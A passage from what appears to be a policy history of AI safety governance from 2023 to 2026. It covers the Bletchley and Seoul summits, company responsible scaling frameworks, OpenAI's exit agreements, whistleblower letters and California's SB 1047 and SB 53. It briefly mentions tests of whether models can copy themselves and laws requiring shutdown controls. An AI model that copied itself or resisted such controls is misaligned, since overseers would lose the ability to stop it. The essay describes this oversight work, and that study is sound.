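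Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in a speech in London on 1 November, during the summit, and said it would write guidelines for evaluating AI risks. Cleverly denied that the Americans had upstaged their hosts. The American institute had about a tenth of the British one's budget and did not secure agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models until August 2024. Both institutes later changed their names. The British one kept its standing with developers. It was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

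### Bengio's report and the G7 code

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international and independent "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Bengio agreed to chair it, with an advisory panel of government nominees. A first version appeared at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it later became the International AI Safety Report. Hassabis had called in 2023 for something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments, but others had made similar suggestions.

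The report fits Haas's theory better than anything else agreed at Bletchley. Governments that were unsure what to believe asked a group of experts what the evidence showed. They put Bengio, a scientist who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, in charge. His job was to summarise the science, and the report does not recommend policies.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had launched their own talks on AI in Hiroshima in May 2023, a few days before Sunak met the chief executives. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Many of its eleven points resemble the White House commitments, but it also asks developers to publish their policies for managing risk and to protect personal data and intellectual property, which the White House list did not.

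The G7 code gave companies much more guidance than the Bletchley Declaration did. But no company had to sign it, the G7 left monitoring for later, and China was not involved. The code, Biden's order, the American institute and the declaration all came out within three days. Officials in several capitals were plainly working to the same date, which gives some support to the view that governments act when they see that others are about to act. Politico, quoted in The Week, reported that American and European officials found Sunak's summit an "irritating distraction" from their own plans.

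### Who was invited

Ministers told the UK Parliament a week later that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit, but far fewer people attended. The guests came from governments, companies, academia and a selection of civil society groups. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the groups were American or British if this was a global conversation. She found the important decisions "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room."

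Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, wrote to Sunak that he had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving large technology companies a prominent place. They cited harms people already faced, such as losing a job or a loan because of an algorithm. Outside the gates, a few protesters from the campaign group Pause AI called for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The unions and the protesters disagreed about which dangers mattered most, and neither group had a say in the summit.

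On the eve of the summit, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told an industry reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who had criticised the closed talks at the White House in July, saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

Kak also saw a gain for the critics. Early signs had suggested a summit almost entirely about distant dangers, but she thought the scope had widened late in the process to include nearer ones. The programme supports her view. The scope the government set out in September concentrated on misuse and loss of control, but one of the first day's roundtables covered how frontier AI might affect society, including through bias and the disruption of elections. No available record shows who asked for the change.

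### The distraction argument

Many of these critics thought that talk of extinction was itself harmful. The AI Now Institute later argued that such fears had often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI and drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws. Timnit Gebru suspected that the warnings were a diversion, because some of the people giving them were also investing heavily in AI companies. A 2023 Nature editorial said that the doomsday story encouraged an AI race between countries and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

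In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues tried to turn these complaints into an argument that could be checked. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harm.

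Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of this argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. As for politicians, Biden's executive order dealt with bias and fraud as well as catastrophe, and in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics, judged by web searches and by funding for ethics organisations, had held steady or grown. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

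One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, but the argument is still persuasive against the broad claim. People can worry about two things at once, and the legislative record suggests they did.

It is less persuasive about Bletchley, because a two-day summit has limited sessions and seats, and inviting one guest can mean leaving out a union. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the summit emphasised existential risk, and reply that climate summits also put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But governments hold separate summits on biodiversity, and nobody held a summit that autumn on workers being dismissed by algorithms. The government also gave less money to Britain's existing regulators, announcing £10 million in February 2024 to help them deal with AI, a tenth of what it had given the taskforce. It is unclear whether the regulators would have got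 more if nobody had mentioned extinction. In March 2023, before Sunak took up the subject, the government already planned to leave present harms to those regulators.

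## 2023 to 2024: How company safety frameworks spread

At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that outsiders should test frontier models, but not on what a company should do if a test found something dangerous. ARC Evals, a small research group in California, had proposed that developers name in advance the test results that would make them stop. In May 2024, eight months after a company first put the idea in its policy, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks built around it.

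### If-then commitments

ARC Evals, now called METR, was part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. ARC Evals was the outside group that had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and had also tested one of Anthropic's models. In late 2023 it was planning to become an independent organisation.

METR set out its proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). People in the field now call its central promise an if-then commitment. If a test shows that a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have the specified safeguards in place before continuing.

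In one of the group's examples, a future model might be able to guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would then need to prevent users from getting such help and protect the model's weights from theft. The developer should not let anyone use the model, including its own staff, if it lacked reliable barriers to misuse, and should stop developing further models with that ability if its security was not good enough. A full policy would also say when tests take place, how outsiders can check that the developer is following the policy, and how to prevent rushed changes to it.

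The group hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, those who feared disaster would get a halt when danger appeared, and those who expected no danger would lose very little. But the group admitted that the science of such tests was very new, and nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

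Researchers argued about the idea on web forums that October. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies were concrete. A reply listed in elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), an index page on the forum LessWrong, called the idea "Risk Management Done Wrong". Much of the disagreement was about the burden of proof. Under an if-then commitment, a developer continues until a test shows danger, but many critics wanted developers to stop until they could show that continuing was safe.

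### A worked example: Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.

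A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-copying. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training such a model further, Anthropic would need security that terrorists and criminal hackers were unlikely to beat, and that even a state could beat only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only after leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, and failed.

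Anthropic timed its tests by "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units. Anthropic aimed to set its warning threshold at a sixth of that level, or 100 units, and promised to test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a test just below 100 finds nothing and the next comes just below 400. By then the model has passed the threshold but is still well below 600, so Anthropic has time to act. This only works if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute and the testers can draw out the model's full abilities.

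If the alarm went off, Anthropic would follow a set procedure:

- If the safeguards for the next level were ready, it would activate them and continue training.
- If they were not, it would pause training and investigate.
- If it decided that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place.
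- If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive would consider deleting them.

This was far more specific than anything the companies had promised the White House two months earlier, and an outsider with the right records could check whether Anthropic had complied. The weak point was the third step, which let a company that wanted to resume training decide that its own alarm was too sensitive. The misuse threshold was also vague, since nobody had said how large a "substantial" increase in risk was. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank comparison of the policy with British guidance, tentatively suggested using annual probabilities instead, with the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower than the ASL-4 threshold.

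Both Anthropic and ARC Evals allowed exceptions. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and that it would consult governments first. ARC Evals would have let a developer continue if its rivals' work was dangerous enough and the developer had tried everything else, but the developer would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the company's policy. The policy was never meant to be permanent, and Anthropic replaced it with a very different version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

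Anthropic's policy seems to have been inspired by ARC Evals' work, even though ARC Evals published its own proposal a week after the policy. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired its approach. This is good evidence, because a company has little reason to credit others for a policy it is proud of.

ARC Evals in turn credited Christiano with much of the content, and thanked Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language. Apart from Karnofsky, who had helped run a major funder, these were researchers with no authority over any company or ministry. But they could get a draft to people who had that authority, which makes them elite actors in this decision even though few people outside the field knew their names. The part played by Anthropic's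 mid-level staff is harder to judge because the announcement doesn't name the employees who wrote the policy.

### Britain asks for policies

In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Officials wanted answers on nine subjects, six of which came from the White House commitments. The first was "responsible capability scaling", the British name for the idea ARC Evals had developed. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces the nine headings and dates its original letter to 5 October. British officials had therefore taken up the idea no more than about two weeks after Anthropic published its policy, and possibly before.

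Christiano may have brought the idea of company safety frameworks to UK officials, though no public record settles this. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers announced his seat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board on the day that Anthropic's policy took effect. He had the opportunity, but officials were also in formal talks with the companies from 4 September and could have heard of the idea from Anthropic.

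Six companies answered the request on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that several of them were already putting responsible capability scaling into action. But a company could answer without setting out a framework, because it could describe its existing safety work under the nine headings without naming any result that would make it stop.

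The UK government published its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the same day. It kept the main structure, with thresholds fixed in advance and safeguards tied to each. It also recommended setting a lower "buffer" threshold to avoid overshooting, much as Anthropic had done. It was stricter than Anthropic in asking companies to tell governments when a model reached a threshold, and to make thresholds so specific that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. But all of this was optional. The government described the guidance as a "potential menu" and said that companies were best placed to decide what applied to them.

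Before the summit, Donelan predicted "some agreement with companies" on the idea, which she called a "smoke alarm", according to AJ Bell's *UK tech secretary aims for deal over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’*. The summit produced no such agreement. A week later she told the House of Commons that publishing the policies had ensured "a race to the top", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Anthropic had used the same phrase when it announced its policy, but the phrase is too common to be strong evidence that she took it from the company.

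Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, objected to adopting the companies' vocabulary at all. In *Figuring on Biggering*, he pointed out that Facebook's dangers changed when it grew from a website in a Harvard dormitory to a network with billions of users. Testing the software would not have revealed those dangers. If officials think of scaling as building more capable models, they may overlook the harm from more people using existing models.

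### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Like Anthropic, both used effective compute to decide when to test. OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, the same interval Anthropic used. The three companies probably didn't choose such an unusual unit independently, though each could have decided on its own to test more capable models again.

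Later frameworks were looser about what a company would do if a model became dangerous. Anthropic had listed the ASL-3 safeguards in advance. OpenAI promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level or pause if it couldn't, but didn't specify how it would reduce the risk. Google DeepMind promised to make a plan once a model triggered an early-warning test.

The second AI summit, hosted jointly by Britain and South Korea, opened on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that day. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia as well as the large American companies. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France.

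| Document | If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | What the company may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| METR, September 2023 | The developer pauses further capability improvements | Whether reckless rivals justify carrying on, if it admits the danger |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training | Whether the test was too cautious |
| UK Government, October 2023 | The developer has made preparations to pause | Whether to follow the guidance at all |
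| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The developer does not develop or deploy the model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Where to set the threshold, and how to test for it |

The Seoul promise is in one way the firmest of the four, because companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. But each company sets its own threshold, and can set it so high that the extreme case never comes. Companies were supposed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments set no interval for testing, and they replaced the British guidance's request to tell governments when a model reaches a threshold with a more general promise to share information with them. Companies also had to explain how outsiders were involved in checking their frameworks, "if at all", so a company could comply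 by stating that it involved no outsiders.

The Seoul document also repeats the White House pledge. A single paragraph lists all eight of the July 2023 commitments in their original order, from red-teaming to helping with the world's greatest challenges. As in the pledge, the labelling commitment covers AI-generated sound and images but not text.

When sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had frameworks with thresholds. The other thirteen promised to write one within about nine months, though some of them employed few people who knew how to test for dangerous capabilities. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional signatories as late as February 2025. Sceptics already had a reason to doubt the pledges. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited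 a Politico report that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had yet to provide access for it. When the magazine asked about mandatory rules, a British government spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Why rivals wrote similar documents

Shared advisers and former colleagues are the best explanation for why the early frameworks look alike. Christiano and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and ARC Evals had tested models for both companies. These ties could easily account for details like effective compute, but they can't explain why Samsung or Amazon signed the Seoul commitments.

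OpenAI's framework came out three months after Anthropic's, when no summit was near, so it looks like a response to its rival. Anthropic had said it hoped for this. But OpenAI didn't want to use Anthropic's term, "responsible scaling". In its reply to the British government, it preferred "risk-informed development", because a model can become much more capable without becoming larger. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan then spoke of "responsible, risk-informed capability scaling", which looks like an attempt to please both companies.

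Government deadlines best explain the timing. Six companies published policies on the same day because a minister had asked them to, and Google DeepMind released its framework just before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. If the companies had only been copying one another, the dates would have been more spread out. The deadlines worked even though there was no penalty for missing them, perhaps because executives would be standing next to ministers at the summits.

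Anthropic's first policy is harder to attribute to a deadline, although the company wrote that it was following the spirit of government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, as well as ARC Evals. It also wanted to influence those governments. It hoped its policy would give policymakers "useful inspiration", and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) it wrote that risk governance should be "exportable". A company whose practice becomes the standard has less to change when a law is passed. Anthropic's hope was realistic, since California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

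ARC Evals wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that outsiders would probably demand higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves. No public document shows a company adopting a framework to prevent legislation, as opposed to shaping it, but a company with that motive would be unlikely to write it down.

There is little record of people outside this circle influencing the frameworks. ARC Evals reworded a paragraph in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to offer its policies as a substitute for regulation. Alongside the companies' policies, the British government published a survey in which 62% of Britons supported a government-backed institute to test powerful AI. The government did not report asking them which test results should make a company stop.

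### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Zhipu, a start-up that sells language models to businesses, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others before the summit, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body that takes guidance from China's industry ministry, organized the commitments, and a think tank under the same ministry announced them. They were voluntary, but a Chinese company would find it hard to treat a request from a body with ties to the ministry as optional. Industry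 pledges have also led to law in China before. According to Singer, the alliance's recommendations of 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Singer finds that some of the wording in the Chinese companies' commitments is identical to the Seoul text and concludes that Seoul probably inspired them directly. Both groups of signatories promised to red-team their models, be open about what the models can and cannot do, support research on risks and use AI to help solve global problems. Most of these promises in the Seoul text came from the White House pledge. The Chinese companies promised more than the Seoul signatories on data and infrastructure security, and they added a clause on open-source models, which several of them publish.

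The Chinese commitments, unlike Seoul's, do not emphasize thresholds that a company must not cross or what it will do if it reaches one. The Chinese companies therefore adopted much of the older American pledge but little of ARC Evals's idea. Singer suggests that the government wanted to encourage AI to help the economy, and that strict limits might have reminded investors of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Another possible reason is that Chinese law already required providers of public chatbots to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so the companies' promise to assess models before making them public was partly a promise to obey the law. However, those assessments dealt mostly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophic risks.

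A revised version in July 2025 came somewhat closer to the Seoul text. Zhang and colleagues report that it called on signatories to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and that five more companies signed. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. One red line concerns making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. The framework has the full if-then structure, but the two organizations offered it as an example for developers to adopt, and it binds no company.

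## 2024 to 2026: Employees, campaigners and legislators press for binding rules

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a new Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, a few days before OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments, and the company disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had failed to give the team the promised computing power. Leike wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NBC Los Angeles.

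Nobody outside OpenAI could make it keep that promise. Over the next two years, employees, campaigners and legislators tried to make such promises enforceable, with some success in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The American laws mostly require a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, but let the developer decide how strict the plan is.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

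In the week of the resignations, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

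Sam Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that he had not known about the provision. The following Wednesday Vox published leaked company documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the threat. He may have signed them without reading them. That Wednesday he and other executives also answered employees' questions about the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

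On Thursday OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. The exceptions were those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from disparaging them.

OpenAI gave way in about a week, far faster than Google had over Project Maven. It had kept the clause while few outsiders knew about it, and then conceded almost exactly what its critics wanted, which suggests that exposure by current and former staff caused the change. The journalist who published the documents depended on these staff even more than they depended on the journalist. If Altman was right that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, the company gave up a threat but no money.

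### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

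The signatories argued that AI companies knew much more than anyone else about the dangers of their systems and had little obligation to share what they knew. Until governments could oversee the companies, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

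| What the signatories asked of companies | What happened |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risks, and no financial retaliation | OpenAI had dropped most of its non-disparagement terms twelve days earlier |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI had opened an anonymous line in April 2024, but its own staff handle the reports. California later required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel |
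| Freedom to raise concerns with the public and outside bodies, while protecting trade secrets | OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. It recognises reports to government agencies |
| No retaliation for making confidential information public after other channels fail | OpenAI still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets, apart from disclosures that the law protects |

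OpenAI made its largest concession and created its hotline before the letter came out, so the letter cannot have caused either. When the letter came out, the company pointed to the hotline and its safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI (2026) says some hotline reports may go to the board's audit committee but does not mention an independent body like the one the signatories wanted.

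The letter helped to attract politicians' attention. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, America's financial regulator. Grassley (2024) was concerned that the company's agreements were stopping employees from going to the authorities. In a separate letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, cited the employees' open letter. They quoted the employees as having "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but the open letter does not contain those words or accuse any company by name.

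OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises insiders, found that the expanded policy at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations and treated AI safety as a separate subject for complaints. OpenAI told the group that it had begun the revision before seeing the recommendations. California's new law probably explains the revision better, since the policy cites it. The Information reported that Anthropic had taken similar steps first.

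Other developers moved more slowly. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had whistleblowing policies but kept them private, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. By January 2026 Anthropic had published a policy for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published any whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI.

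Even a good internal channel may be risky to use. AIWI cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who had reported internally. It advises insiders to see an independent lawyer first.

Twelve former OpenAI employees tried the courts instead. In April 2025 they asked a federal judge to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots and the mission that had attracted them. They were joining a case brought by the owner of a rival AI company, which shows how few ways they had to enforce the mission themselves.

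### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group that promotes a bill can be its official sponsor, and SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, linked to the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. These groups were elite actors in this decision because sponsors work directly with a bill's author, although such groups are usually called campaigners. Most of the bill's other supporters were non-elite actors.

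The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed safety protocols before training began and a way to shut the model down. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A new state board would have overseen the rules.

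Industry objections changed the bill, though not always in the way the objectors wanted. An early version exempted developers from most duties if they certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers could not test a model before it existed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded by removing the exemption, so that every developer covered by the bill would have to assess its models. It also made outside audits compulsory from 2028. The committee did accommodate open-source developers, who had complained that they could not shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. It excluded copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement.

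The bill's supporters included more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and many artists and youth leaders. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". Opponents included OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and several California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. The AI Alliance, an industry group that favours open development, argued that the bill would burden open-source projects and limit start-ups' access to advanced models. OpenAI wanted the federal government to write the rules. Two signatories of the Right to Warn letter, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised OpenAI, their former employer, for opposing the bill after Altman had called for regulation.

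Bengio compared the bill's safety requirements to what the companies had already promised the White House, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The comparison was sound for testing, but the companies had never promised the White House that they would build shutdown controls or hire auditors.

The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

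Senator Scott Wiener replied that Governor Newsom thought the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he added that he would have welcomed these criticisms while he could still amend the text. Teri Olle, who directed one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, blamed the technology industry's money and influence.

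### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked three prominent academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group reported in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. In July, Wiener expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to include many of the group's recommendations, as Encode AI (2025) announced. Newsom signed the bill that September.

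| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with reasonable safeguards against critical harm | The developer writes a framework, publishes it and must follow it |
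| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown control | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | The developer explains how it uses outside assessors |
| Whistleblowers | Protected employees, contractors and subcontractors | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

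Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offence could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model covered, ten times the limit in SB 53. SB 53's $1 million limit is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for its main duties.

The duty to publish a framework is the clearest link between the voluntary commitments and the law. A large developer must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its security for model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. California can fine it for failing to follow its own framework or for making materially false statements about the risks. But the law sets no threshold and does not require anyone to pause. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own commitments, a cautious lawyer might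 advise it to commit to less.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how amendments weakened the bill in its final weeks. The amendments dropped audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. According to the analysis, these changes were made "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence that industry opposition weakened the text.

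The whistleblower section addresses one of the Right to Warn signatories' central complaints by protecting an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The working group had also found that many existing protections cover only reports of lawbreaking. The employees may have influenced the group's report, but specialists in whistleblowing already knew of the problem, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

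The protection is also narrower than the signatories wanted. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger may not qualify. It protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to the press. The late amendments also removed contractors, including outside red-teamers. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies than to constrain them, which makes pressure from workers more important. She means researchers and engineers, and leaves out the people who label data and moderate content. SB 53 also excludes many of those people, because they are contractors.

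Unions supported both bills. Other people had designed SB 53, but unions helped pass it, and its registered supporters included SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and a council of iron workers. The law gives labour organisations three of the 14 seats on a body that will plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but contains nothing about layoffs or surveillance at work. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom vetoed the AI bill unions most wanted, SB 7, which they had sponsored to limit employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

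### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 do not explain why he signed SB 53. If his main objection to SB 1047 was that it ignored small but dangerous models, he should have objected to SB 53 too, because it kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold that excluded small companies from its main duties. SB 53 also ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. It partly meets his demand for adaptability by having state officials recommend updates to its definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

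The second bill placed a much lighter burden on developers, who no longer faced audits, a ban on releasing dangerous models or large penalties. Newsom had also received advice from a working group he had chosen himself, and one leading developer supported the bill. He most likely changed his mind because of the lighter burden on industry, though the working group may have made it easier for him to sign. Evidence such as a private memo could still show that he cared more about the experts' approval.

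Anthropic's support mattered because other companies could no longer say that no frontier developer could work under the bill. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047, even after Wiener accepted some of its amendments. It told legislators that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and would formalise what it and several rivals already did. It argued that without a law, competition would give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

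This fits the commercial explanation for commitments well, but the law would also make it harder for Anthropic to quietly abandon its own promises.

Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. They argued that the bill should regulate risky models regardless of the developer's size, and cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had built a powerful model cheaply. The working group had made the same point. The trade groups also worried about trade secrets, thought existing whistleblower law was enough, and said a $1 million fine was excessive for what could be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

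Their best argument was about small developers. But others in the industry had fought SB 1047 because they feared it would hurt start-ups, so no threshold could have satisfied everyone. Asking for time to correct mistakes was reasonable for a company that had filed a form late, but much less so for one that had ignored its own safety plan. Anthropic's position on whistleblowers is hard to determine. It praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections" in its letter, but The Information reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had lobbied against laws that contained such protections.

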